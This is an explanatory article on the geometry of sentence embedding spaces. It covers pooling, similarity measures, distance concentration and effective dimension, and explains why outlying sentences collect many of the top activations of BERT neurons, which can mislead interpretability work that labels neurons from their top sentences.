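# How the geometry of sentence embedding spaces affects clustering and the interpretation of activations

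## Sentence embeddings, distances and top activations

A sentence embedding is a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers that a language model assigns to a whole sentence. Sentences with related meanings tend to receive nearby vectors, so search systems can retrieve passages by comparing vectors, and analysts can group texts to find the themes of a large collection.

Researchers also use the vectors to study what a language model has learned. Some group nearby vectors into clusters and look for what the texts in each cluster have in common. Others pick a direction in the space and read the sentences whose vectors lie furthest along it. The results of both methods depend on how far apart the vectors lie, whether a few lie far from the rest, and whether most of the variation runs along a few directions.

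### From tokens to one vector

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. It does this in layers. In every layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so by the last layer "bank" has one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. A sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve vectors, and pooling turns them into one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write pooling as a weighted sum:

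x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, usually from the last layer, and the common methods differ only in the weights. The BERT model places a special "CLS" token in front of every input, and CLS pooling puts all the weight on that token. Mean pooling gives each of the n tokens the weight 1/n. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final token.

Which token vectors to use for a sentence embedding depends largely on the model's kind of attention. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, so either the first token's vector or the average of all the vectors can represent it. In a causal model, the kind that generates text, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. The embedding models in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to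 Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) follow this pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, append an end-of-text token to the input of a causal model and take its last-layer vector, which has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on model size. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, convert a causal model to bidirectional attention, average the token vectors, map the average to 768 numbers and scale the result to length one.

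Every pooling method loses some information. The end token's vector depends heavily on the words near the end of the text, a bias that *Causal2Vec* (2025) tries to correct. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, preserves signals that only a few tokens carry but is more sensitive to outliers. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), max pooling worked best for detecting social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for environmental ones. In the tests for *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), averaging did better than a learned attention pooler with many more parameters.

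Two texts with quite different token vectors can have the same average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how badly this affects real models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two texts have similar averages but their token vectors scatter differently around those averages. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT had a mean score of 0.396. Two embedding models built on BERT by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together, had mean scores of 0.029 and 0.018. Training for embedding often lowers the score, but a version of the small model MiniLM trained this way scored higher than the original (0.313 against 0.242).

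### Contrastive training

Pooling alone gives poor sentence vectors. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, ranked sentence pairs by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and compared the ranking with human similarity ratings on seven test sets. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, BERT's CLS vector scored 29.19 and the average of its token vectors scored 54.81. GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored higher than both, at 61.32. After BERT was trained further on about a million labelled sentence pairs, the average of its token vectors scored 74.89.

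Speed was the other reason to want a good vector for each sentence. BERT can compare two sentences by processing them together, but comparing all 10,000 sentences in a set this way means processing 49,995,000 pairs, which took about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Embedding the 10,000 sentences separately took about five seconds.

Most embedding models now learn from a contrastive loss. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give it in this form:

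lossᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

The vector hᵢ represents sentence i, hᵢ⁺ represents its partner, and the sum runs over the partners of all the sentences in the training batch. The loss falls as sentence i moves closer to its own partner and further from the other partners in the batch. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in cosine affect the loss. *Causal2Vec* uses τ = 0.05, so raising a pair's cosine by 0.1 multiplies its term by e², about 7.4.

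The sentence pairs used in training determine what "close" means in the embedding space. Gao and colleagues got better results from pairs in which the first sentence implies the second than from paraphrases, the more obvious choice. With 134,000 pairs of each kind, training on implication pairs gave a score of 84.1 on a similarity benchmark, compared with 81.8 for duplicate questions from Quora and 79.7 for machine-made paraphrases. The implication pairs also had the least overlap in wording (39 per cent, against 60 for the Quora questions and 55 for the paraphrases), which gives the model less chance to rely on shared words.

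Current training sets contain much more than paraphrases. Schechter Vera and colleagues pair questions with their answers and web searches with matching pages, so a question should end up near its answer even though the two differ in meaning. They also put a short task description in front of many texts. The same sentence can therefore have different vectors as a search query and as a document, which matters for clustering.

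### Dot product, cosine and distance

Three measures of closeness are in common use. The dot product x·y multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The length of a vector, ‖x‖, is the square root of x·x. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance, ‖x − y‖, is the length of the straight line between the two points. Multiplying out its square connects all three:

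‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

If both vectors have length one, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the distance falls as the cosine rises. The dot product equals the cosine, so all three measures give the same neighbours in the same order.

For other vectors they can disagree, because they treat length differently. Stretch a candidate without turning it and its cosine stays the same. Its dot product keeps growing if the angle is below 90 degrees, while its distance first shrinks and then grows. Suppose a model with only two coordinates gives the query "How do I bake bread?" the vector (4, 3), and the corpus holds three other sentences:

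| Sentence | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baking bread." | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 10 | **1.00** | 3.00 |
| "How do I bake a cake?" | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 | **1.41** |
| "What does 'bread' mean in this song?" | (0, 10) | 10 | **30** | 0.60 | 8.06 |

Each measure gives a different nearest neighbour. Scaling every vector to length one makes the nearest neighbour the same under all of them. The query and "Baking bread." both become (0.8, 0.6), and the squared distances from the query to the three sentences become 0, 0.08 and 0.80, each equal to 2 − 2cos.

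Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen measures on nineteen models. On unscaled vectors, the dot product did worst. Its rank correlation with the correct labels was 0.082 lower than cosine's, while Euclidean distance stayed within about 0.006 of cosine on average. Cosine can still make unrelated sentences look alike when embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that their vectors are spread unevenly over directions.

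### Directions and the sentences that score highest

A direction is a fixed vector v in the embedding space, and the activation of a sentence along it is the dot product x·v, where x is the sentence's embedding. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, call this number the projection score. For a single neuron, v has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else, so the activation is the value of that coordinate. The top-activating sentences are those with the highest activations in a corpus, usually the top ten.

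If v has length one, x·v equals ‖x‖cos(x, v). A sentence can therefore rank high because its vector points along v or because its vector is long. Along the second coordinate of the bread example, the song question ranks first with a value of 10 and the cake question second with 4. Length mattered little in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that most vectors had a length close to 14 and that scaling them generally left the top sentences unchanged.

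Researchers read lists of the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly because they can't tell from its weights what makes it active. Making a list takes only one pass of the corpus through the model and a sort, and reading it takes a few minutes. If all ten sentences are questions about song titles, a researcher might label the neuron "song titles". The method relies on the hypothesis that an activation rises with the presence of some concept, which had already proved fruitful for networks that process images. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) describes the same procedure for neurons inside a model's layers, in which people look for patterns in the inputs with the highest values.

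Sorting sentences by activation gives a top ten for any direction, including a random one. Those ten all come from one end of the ranking and make up 0.006 per cent of the 164,246 Quora questions that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. In their study, the same neuron could seem to represent a different concept in each corpus. They also used BERT's CLS vector without further training. This kind of embedding agreed poorly with human ratings in tests by Reimers and Gurevych, although it did form coherent clusters.

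### Neighbours, clusters, components and features

Nearest-neighbour search returns the k vectors closest to a given one. In a small corpus, the search can compare that vector with every other, while large databases use approximate indexes that skip most comparisons and sometimes miss a neighbour. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures how far a test question lies from a training set by averaging its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to the 100 closest training questions. Nearest neighbours are not always mutual. By Euclidean distance, the song question's nearest neighbour is the cake question, but the cake question's nearest neighbour is "How do I bake bread?".

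K-means divides a corpus into k groups, a number the analyst chooses. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until no vector changes group. Different starting centres can produce different groups, and every sentence is assigned to a group even if the corpus has no natural groups. Scaling the vectors to length one does not make k-means equivalent to grouping by cosine, because the mean of several such vectors usually has a length below one.

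Principal components describe how a set of activation vectors varies. The first, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance after the mean is subtracted. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A single distant vector can strongly influence the components. For the four bread sentences, PC1 accounts for 91 per cent of the variance and points almost directly towards the song question, which alone contributes 65 per cent of the total.

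A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that reconstructs a vector x from a few features in a large learned set. In the simplest design, feature i has the activation fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and the network approximates x by adding up one learned direction per feature, each multiplied by fᵢ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, so that most features are zero for any given input. When fᵢ is above zero, it increases with wᵢ·x, so a feature's top-activating sentences are those whose embeddings have the largest dot product with wᵢ. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) uses a related idea, a learned dictionary of meanings, to study how token vectors combine in a mean-pooled embedding.

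All of these tools return a result for any set of vectors, which leaves two questions. When does a list of top activations describe the model rather than only the corpus that supplied the sentences? When does a cluster reflect the meaning of its texts rather than something else they share, such as their source or language?

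## How distances between sentences are spread

In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of points can be almost equally far apart, so a sentence's nearest neighbour may be barely closer than a sentence on an unrelated subject. In sentence embeddings, the strength of this effect depends more on how many directions hold most of the variance than on the total number of dimensions.

### Distance concentration

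Suppose each of a vector's d coordinates is an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1. For two such random vectors x and y, the difference in any one coordinate has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Summed over all d coordinates, ‖x − y‖² has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so a typical distance is √(2d). A small change s in the squared distance changes the distance by about s/(2√(2d)), so the standard deviation of the distance is about √(8d)/(2√(2d)) = 1, however large d is.

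In 10 dimensions a typical distance is about 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 1, so many distances differ from the typical one by a fifth or more. In 768 dimensions a typical distance is about 39 and the standard deviation is still about 1, which is less than 3 per cent of the distance. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the effect with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions, where none is below 20 and most are around 25. When distances are this similar, a little noise is likely to change which point is a given point's nearest neighbour.

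Cosines also concentrate. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) shows that the cosine between two independent vectors with mean zero stays close to 0, with fluctuations of about 1/√d, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions.

Distances can become nearly equal in high dimensions even when the coordinates aren't independent. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a result about the distances from a query to a fixed number of random items. If the variance of the distance, divided by its squared mean, goes to zero as dimensions are added, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest goes to one. One of their examples meets this condition although every coordinate correlates with every other. In their simulations, the difference between the nearest and farthest distances could already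 become less distinct at 10 to 15 dimensions.

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, measured contrast as the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest distance, and found that this ratio falls as 1/√d in d dimensions. For Euclidean distance, the gap stays bounded as d grows. For Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, the gap grows with √d. With ten random points in 20 dimensions, Manhattan distance gave a higher ratio than Euclidean distance in 97.1 per cent of trials. A higher ratio makes the ranking less fragile, but it doesn't make the top-ranked sentence closer in meaning.

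Beyer and colleagues also described data that do not show the effect. If each point's coordinates are all equal, the points lie on a line, and the problem stays one-dimensional however many coordinates are added. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, that cluster is clearly nearer than the rest, although the order of the items within it means little. Sentence embeddings resemble both cases to some extent, because their coordinates are correlated and texts on the same subject tend to lie together.

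### Effective dimension

The participation ratio is a common measure of how many directions the variance of a set of vectors occupies. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal components. Then

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If n of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, PR is n. Lowering one of those n variances without making it zero puts PR between n − 1 and n, so *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) treats PR as a softer version of rank, the number of directions with nonzero variance. A single strong direction can greatly reduce PR. If one direction of 768 holds half the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, PR is only 4.0. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the variances have to be measured around the mean, because otherwise the mean direction dominates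 the result.

The participation ratio also determines how concentrated the distances are, at least for Gaussian data. Along component i, the difference between two random vectors has variance 2λᵢ, so its square has mean 2λᵢ and variance 8λᵢ². The components are independent, so their means and variances add up:

standard deviation of ‖x − y‖² / mean of ‖x − y‖² = √(8Σλᵢ²) / (2Σλᵢ) = √(2/PR)

The relative spread of the distances is about half that of the squared distances. It is 2.6 per cent with 768 equal variances, as found above, and 15 per cent with PR = 22.

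Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia with several models and with the prompts those models use for different tasks. They reported IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the variance covers all directions. IsoScore equals (PR − 1)/(d − 1), so their results correspond to these effective dimensions:

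| Model | Coordinates | PR with clustering prompts | PR with similarity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 22 | 282 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 26 | 181 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 4,096 | 58 | 219 |
| mE5-large-instruct | 1,024 | 42 | 144 |
| Nomic | 768 | 105 | 164 |

The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. With gte-Qwen2, embeddings of the same texts have about thirteen times as many effective dimensions under similarity prompts as under clustering prompts. The Gaussian formula gives a relative spread of distances of about 4 per cent for similarity prompts and 15 per cent for clustering prompts. Embeddings that form clusters aren't Gaussian, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

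Experiments that shorten the vectors support the low estimates of effective dimension. When Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only 128 of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 coordinates, its clustering score fell by about 0.8 points. The older E5-large has fewer coordinates (1,024) but an effective dimension of a little over 200, and cutting it to 128 coordinates lowered its score by about 13 points. Retrieval needs more directions than clustering, but its vectors can also be compressed. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reduces both the number of coordinates and the precision of each, and three large models keep about 94 to 96 per cent of their retrieval scores at 1 per cent of the storage.

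Other measurements are harder to reconcile. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) reported participation ratios of 15.7 for MiniLM, 16.6 for BGE-base and 16.3 for BGE-large, which have 384, 768 and 1,024 coordinates. E5-small also has 384 coordinates, yet its IsoScore in the Wikipedia test implies a ratio of 150 to 170. Barman and colleagues also found that 17 or 18 components hold 95 per cent of the variance in all three models. With a ratio of about 16, this means that about 17 components have nearly equal variances and the rest have far less. A sample with about 18 tight, well-separated groups of texts would produce this pattern. Effective dimension always depends on the model, the prompt and the corpus, and these figures may reflect the texts more than the models.

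Some papers instead report intrinsic dimension, a more local measure. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated it by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With this method, a curved surface can score low even if it bends through many directions. Their estimates for the models in the table range from 11 to 81. The number of coordinates doesn't explain such estimates well. In the language models that *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) covers, intrinsic dimension changes from layer to layer, although every layer has 4,096 coordinates.

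### Distance from the centre

Some sentences are far from nearly everything else in a corpus. A short calculation shows where they lie. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the embeddings in the corpus and c their mean, the centre. Writing x − yⱼ as (x − c) − (yⱼ − c) and multiplying out the square gives

‖x − yⱼ‖² = ‖x − c‖² + ‖yⱼ − c‖² − 2(x − c)·(yⱼ − c)

Now average over all j. The differences yⱼ − c average to zero, so the last term disappears:

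mean of ‖x − yⱼ‖² = ‖x − c‖² + V

Here V is the total variance, the mean squared distance of the embeddings from the centre. V is the same for every x, so ranking sentences by their mean squared distance to the corpus gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the centre.

The four bread sentences make this easy to check. Their centre is (2.15, 4.55) and their total variance is 13.2. The song question, at (0, 10), has a squared distance of 34.3 from the centre. Adding the variance gives 47.5, which matches the mean of its squared distances to the four sentences, itself included (65, 80, 45 and 0). For the cake question, the sum is 1.0 + 13.2 = 14.2.

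An outlying sentence is one whose embedding lies unusually far from the centre compared with other embeddings, since in many dimensions hardly any vector lies close to the centre. For the 768 Gaussian coordinates, nearly all points lie in a thin shell about 27.7 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) use this shell to explain hubs, which are items that are near neighbours of very many others. In their explanation, points slightly closer to the centre than the rest are also slightly closer to everything else. No natural cut-off separates outlying sentences from the rest, so an analyst has to choose one, such as the furthest 1 per cent.

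Many embedding models scale every vector to length one. The squared distance from a sentence's vector x to the corpus mean c is then 1 + ‖c‖² − 2x·c, and only x·c differs between sentences. Since x·c is the sentence's average cosine with the whole corpus, including itself, the sentences farthest from the mean are those with the lowest average cosine. The same is approximately true for vectors of nearly equal length, such as BERT's.

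Averaging x·c over all sentences gives ‖c‖², so in a large corpus the mean cosine distance between pairs is very close to 1 − ‖c‖². In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for five models on five corpora. On Wikipedia sentences it was 0.261 for gte-large and 0.900 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which correspond to average cosines of about 0.74 and 0.10. The corpus mattered less than the model. For bge-large, the mean distance ranged from 0.505 on scientific abstracts to 0.641 on Wikipedia. A sentence with an average cosine of 0.5 to the rest of the corpus would be an outlier in gte-large but unusually central in OpenAI's model.

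### What an outlying sentence is not

A sentence's vector length is its distance from the origin, while its outlyingness is its distance from the centre. If the centre is (10, 0), a sentence at (1, 0) has a shorter vector than one at (13, 0), with a length of 1 rather than 13, but it is more outlying because it lies 9 from the centre rather than 3. The song question happens to be both the most outlying sentence in its corpus and the one with the longest vector.

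A sentence can also lack close neighbours without being outlying. Suppose half of a corpus is about tax, half is about football, and each half forms a tight cluster. A sentence about how footballers pay tax may fall midway between them, in an empty region very close to the centre. Conversely, if a corpus contains fifty copies of an unusual advertisement, each copy has 49 neighbours at distance zero, yet all fifty may be outlying. Methods that detect outliers by local density, measured for example by the distance to the tenth nearest neighbour, would flag the sentence about footballers' tax and miss the advertisements.

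An embedding space can have an outlier dimension without having any outlying sentences. If coordinate 300 is close to 20 in every embedding, it is also close to 20 in the centre, so subtracting the centre leaves it close to 0. The dimension can still push all the cosines between uncentred embeddings towards 1.

### Text length and pooling

Pooling moves texts towards the centre when it averages over different subjects. Gao, Xu and colleagues show, by multiplying out the square, that if k sentence vectors of length one have a mean cosine distance of C between them, the squared length of their average is 1 − C(k − 1)/k. They also prove that the mean cosine distance between the average and the k sentences is one minus the average's length. For ten sentences, that distance is 0.09 when C = 0.2, so the average represents each sentence well, but 0.32 when C = 0.6.

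Each sentence vector in a corpus can be written as the corpus centre plus a deviation. Averaging the vectors of k randomly chosen sentences keeps the centre and divides the expected squared deviation by k. As k grows, the averages lie closer to the centre, and the cosines between them rise towards 1 because the shared centre makes up more of each average. If the mean cosine between single sentences is 0.4, the mean cosine between averages of ten is about 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/10) = 0.87.

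Real models process a long text as a whole instead of averaging separate sentence vectors, so Gao, Xu and colleagues tested whether their embeddings also crowd together as texts get longer. They lengthened every sentence of a corpus in three ways: by repeating it, which leaves the subject unchanged, by adding the sentences that follow it, and by adding random sentences from the same corpus. On scientific abstracts embedded with bge-large, repeating sentences up to ten times lowered the mean cosine distance only slowly. Adding random sentences lowered it about three times as much, and adding the following sentences fell in between. Most of the crowding therefore came from mixing content, though length alone contributed some.

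They then used 1,000 sentences as queries and checked whether each still retrieved the same neighbours. The top result was almost always the same after repetition, but after mixing, agreement fell to about 0.7 with two-sentence texts and lower with longer ones. This drop probably overstates how much mixing harms retrieval, because when each text also includes the next sentence, most sentences occur in two texts and only one of them counts as the right answer. A text with new content should also have some new neighbours.

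In a corpus that mixes short and long texts, therefore, a long text that covers several subjects tends to lie near the centre, and a short one about a single unusual subject tends to lie far out. A list of outlying texts may then partly be a list of short ones. Splitting long texts into pieces of similar length before embedding them reduces this effect, and comparing each text's length with its distance from the centre shows how much of it remains.

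## Why outlying sentences collect the top activations

A small group of outlying sentences can account for many of the top activations of a model's neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 164,246 Quora questions through BERT and listed the ten that most activated each of its 768 neurons. The 1 per cent of sentences farthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of the 7,680 places on those lists.

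### The count on Quora questions

One sentence held 56 places, another 40 and a third 32. In total, 4,551 different sentences filled the 7,680 places. If the places had gone to sentences at random, about 7,500 different sentences would have appeared, because few of the 164,246 sentences would have been picked twice.

The most distant 1 per cent, about 1,640 sentences, held an average of 2.2 places each, about ninety times the average of 0.025 for all other sentences. The places were still spread across many sentences. The top three together held 128 places, or 1.7 per cent of the total, and most sentences that appeared in the lists did so only once or twice.

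Many of the outlying sentences have an unusual form, such as nested quotation marks or formulas. A researcher who saw the same formula among the top-activating sentences for several dozen neurons might conclude that BERT uses all those neurons for mathematics. Someone who read the top sentences for only one neuron wouldn't see the repetition and might label that neuron "formulas".

### Why distance from the centre matters

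Take a sentence with embedding x, the centre c, and a random direction v of length one. The sentence's activation relative to the centre is

(x − c)·v = ‖x − c‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between x − c and v. Over all random directions in d dimensions, this number averages zero and has a standard deviation of ‖x − c‖/√d. A sentence twice as far from the centre therefore has activations that spread twice as widely. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) derives the same relation from the other side. It fixes a vector u and draws the other vector at random with independent coordinates, and the variance of the dot product is then proportional to ‖u‖².

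The relation holds exactly for neurons on average, even though they aren't random directions. The squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length, so a sentence's squared activation relative to the centre, averaged over all 768 neurons, is ‖x − c‖²/768. This average doesn't show which neurons have the large values, or whether those values are high or low. A sentence with a very low activation on a neuron would appear at the bottom of that neuron's ranking.

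A sentence 1.45 times as far out as the others has about 2.1 times their average squared activation. This small advantage can produce a ninetyfold difference in top-ten places because the list includes only the extreme end of the ranking. Ten places among 164,246 sentences is one for every 16,425, and in a Gaussian distribution a value that rare lies about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean.

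As an illustration, suppose that 99 per cent of the sentences have Gaussian activations with standard deviation 1, and that the remaining 1 per cent lie 1.45 times as far out and so have a standard deviation of 1.45. Let Q(t) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 exceeds t. The activation t needed for a place in the top ten then solves

162,604 Q(t) + 1,642 Q(t/1.45) = 10

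The solution is t ≈ 4.0. An ordinary sentence has to reach 4.0 of its own standard deviations, which about 1 in 31,000 do. An outlying sentence has to reach only 2.76 of its own, which about 1 in 340 do. On average, the list contains 5.2 ordinary sentences and 4.8 outlying ones, so the outlying 1 per cent of the corpus fills 48 per cent of the places. This share would be 22 per cent with a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.45, and 57 per cent with a factor of 1.5.

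The factor of 1.45 is the value that reproduces the observed share, not a measurement. It shows that the outlying sentences don't have to be extremely distant. The calculation also assumes that the tail is Gaussian. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025) argues that the dot products of one query with a large collection of embeddings are approximately Gaussian, because each is a sum over many coordinates. However, a good fit in the middle of a distribution is weak evidence about values four standard deviations out.

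The illustration also does not explain how one sentence could hold 56 top-ten places. If all outlying sentences were equally far out, each would hold about two places, and a count near 56 would be practically impossible. To reach the top ten for 56 of 768 neurons, a sentence would have to lie about 2.75 times as far out as an ordinary one. Alternatively, many neurons may respond to the same oddity in a text, so a sentence that ranks high for one tends to rank high for the others.

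Outlying sentences are much less likely to collect the top activations along a direction that strongly marks a concept. Suppose 200 sentences in the corpus contain the concept, and it raises their activations by 5 standard deviations. About ten of them will exceed 6.6 standard deviations, and hardly any outlying sentences will. Outlying sentences collect the most top activations along directions where no concept stands out clearly, which are also the directions a researcher would find hardest to label.

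### Length bias in inner product search

Finding the top-activating sentences along a direction v is a case of maximum inner product search, a standard problem in database research. The task is to find the items whose vectors have the largest dot products with a query vector, which here is v. Researchers in that field have studied a closely related bias towards items with long vectors. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* points out that an item may not even be the best match for itself. If a collection contains both v and 2v, the query v has a larger dot product with 2v than with v.

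Liu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, measured this bias towards long vectors in four collections. For each collection, they found the exact top ten items for 1,000 queries and counted how many of these 10,000 results were among the longest 5 per cent of items. The longest items made up 87.5 per cent of the results for a million word vectors, 89.5 per cent for 136,736 items from a music recommendation dataset, 93.1 per cent for 2.3 million image descriptors from ImageNet, and 100 per cent for five million descriptors of small images.

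The long items weren't always much longer than the rest. In the music collection, an item needed to be only 1.16 times the median length to be in the top 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues calculated that, when both dot products are positive, an item of this length scores higher than one of median length in 56 per cent of comparisons. (Their formula, (2/π)·arctan(1.16), gives about 55 per cent.) Over all cases the longer item scores higher exactly half the time, because its dot products are also more likely to be very low, so length is an advantage only among the highest scores.

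The tail calculation explains only part of the bias in the music collection. If 5 per cent of the 136,736 items have vectors 1.16 times as long as the rest and the queries are random directions, the long items get about 29 per cent of the places. That is nearly six times their share of the collection but far below the observed 89.5 per cent. Part of the gap arises because 1.16 is the smallest advantage in the group, and some items are longer. The queries probably matter too, because they were vectors for individual users rather than random directions. If the vectors of popular songs are long and close in direction to those of most users, these songs will score high for nearly everyone.

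Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Norm-Ranging LSH for Maximum Inner Product Search*, note that vector lengths vary considerably in most applications of this kind of search, and that real datasets often include a few vectors far longer than most. By contrast, *RSLM* (2026) reports that most modern embedding models output vectors of length one, as was the case in four of the five datasets it tested. Such embeddings have no length bias, but some can still lie much farther from the centre than others.

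### Why larger collections strengthen the effect

Liu and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from the ImageNet collection. Sampling doesn't change the distribution of lengths, but the longest 5 per cent made up a larger share of the top ten in larger samples.

They explain this by multiplying the chances that a shorter item beats each of the longer ones. With many longer items, the product becomes tiny. This overstates the effect because the shorter item's score enters every comparison, so the comparisons aren't independent. Among n random items of equal length, each has a 1/n chance of ranking first, but multiplying n − 1 chances of one half gives a far smaller number.

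The tail calculation leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. If the list stays at ten places while the collection grows, the activation t needed for a place rises. For an item r times as far out as the rest, the chance of exceeding t, divided by the chance for an ordinary item, is roughly

r · exp[ ½t²(1 − 1/r²) ]

This ratio grows quickly with t. The table gives the expected share of the top ten when 1 per cent of items lie farther out than the others, under the same Gaussian assumptions as before:

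| Items in the collection | 1.3 times as far | 1.45 times as far | 1.5 times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 15% | 18% |
| 164,246 | 22% | 48% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | 78% | 87% |

A researcher who moves to a larger corpus to find clearer examples may therefore get lists with more outlying sentences. Lengthening the list in proportion to the corpus prevents this. The top 61 of a million sentences are about the same fraction of the corpus as the top ten of 164,246, and 48 per cent of them are again outlying.

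### Sentences that can never rank first

Some items can't have the highest activation along any direction. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this in *Stolen Probability* for points inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the collection. A point inside the hull is a weighted average of the points at its corners, so its activation along any direction is the same weighted average of their activations, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

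One study examined language models that choose the next word by taking the dot product of a context vector with every word vector. For each word, it recorded the highest probability the model ever gave that word. In a model with 100 dimensions, these highest probabilities averaged 0.018 per cent for the top 500 words inside the convex hull of the word vectors and 89.2 per cent for the top 500 other words. The figure for the inside words rose with the number of dimensions. In a stronger model with 200 dimensions, the averages were 40.0 and 97.3 per cent. The method for deciding which words lie inside the hull was approximate.

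In many dimensions, most collections have few points inside the hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) cites a result that if points are drawn uniformly from a ball and their number grows only in proportion to the dimension, the probability that none lies inside the hull of the others goes to one. For language models, *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) found that words that can never rank first are possible but rare in practice.

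Nearly every Quora question may therefore have the highest projection along some direction in BERT's space. But for a question close to the centre, the range of such directions is tiny, so the 768 neurons are unlikely to include one. At least 95 per cent of the questions had to be missing from the top-activation lists, because the lists had only 7,680 places. Absence from these lists is therefore weaker evidence of an unusual position than the absence from neighbour lists that defines an antihub.

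### Centring and scaling

Subtracting the mean from every embedding is a common correction for uneven embedding spaces, but it can't change a ranking along a fixed direction. For each sentence,

(x − c)·v = x·v − c·v

and c·v is the same number for all of them. In the bread example, the activations along the second coordinate are 3, 1.2, 4 and 10. The centre's second coordinate is 4.55, so after centring they become −1.55, −3.35, −0.55 and 5.45. The song question still ranks first and the order of the others is the same. Subtracting any other fixed vector would also leave the order unchanged.

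The centre c adds the same amount to every sentence's activation, so only the deviations x − c affect the order. Distance from the centre therefore matters for top activations even when the embeddings are uncentred. Nearest-neighbour search is different because the query is itself a sentence, so centring changes the query as well as the items.

Scaling every vector to length one can change the ranking, because it divides each activation by a different number. It changed little in BERT, where the lengths are nearly equal. However, vectors of equal length can still lie at different distances from the centre. Suppose all vectors have length 14 and the centre has length 12. The mean squared distance from the centre is then 14² − 12² = 52, which corresponds to a distance of 7.2. A sentence whose vector has a cosine of 0.69 with the centre, compared with an average of 0.86, lies at a distance of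 about 10.5, which is 1.45 times as far out.

An analyst can remove the advantage of outlying sentences by centring the embeddings and then scaling them to unit length. This ranks sentences by the cosine between x − c and v, so a sentence's distance from the centre no longer affects its rank. The scaling also magnifies the deviations of sentences close to the centre, including deviations that mean little.

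### What the count leaves open

The Quora count covers one corpus and one kind of embedding, BERT's CLS vector. A corpus of edited prose with few formulas or nested quotations might have fewer outlying sentences, or different kinds of them. No one appears to have published a repeat of the count on another model.

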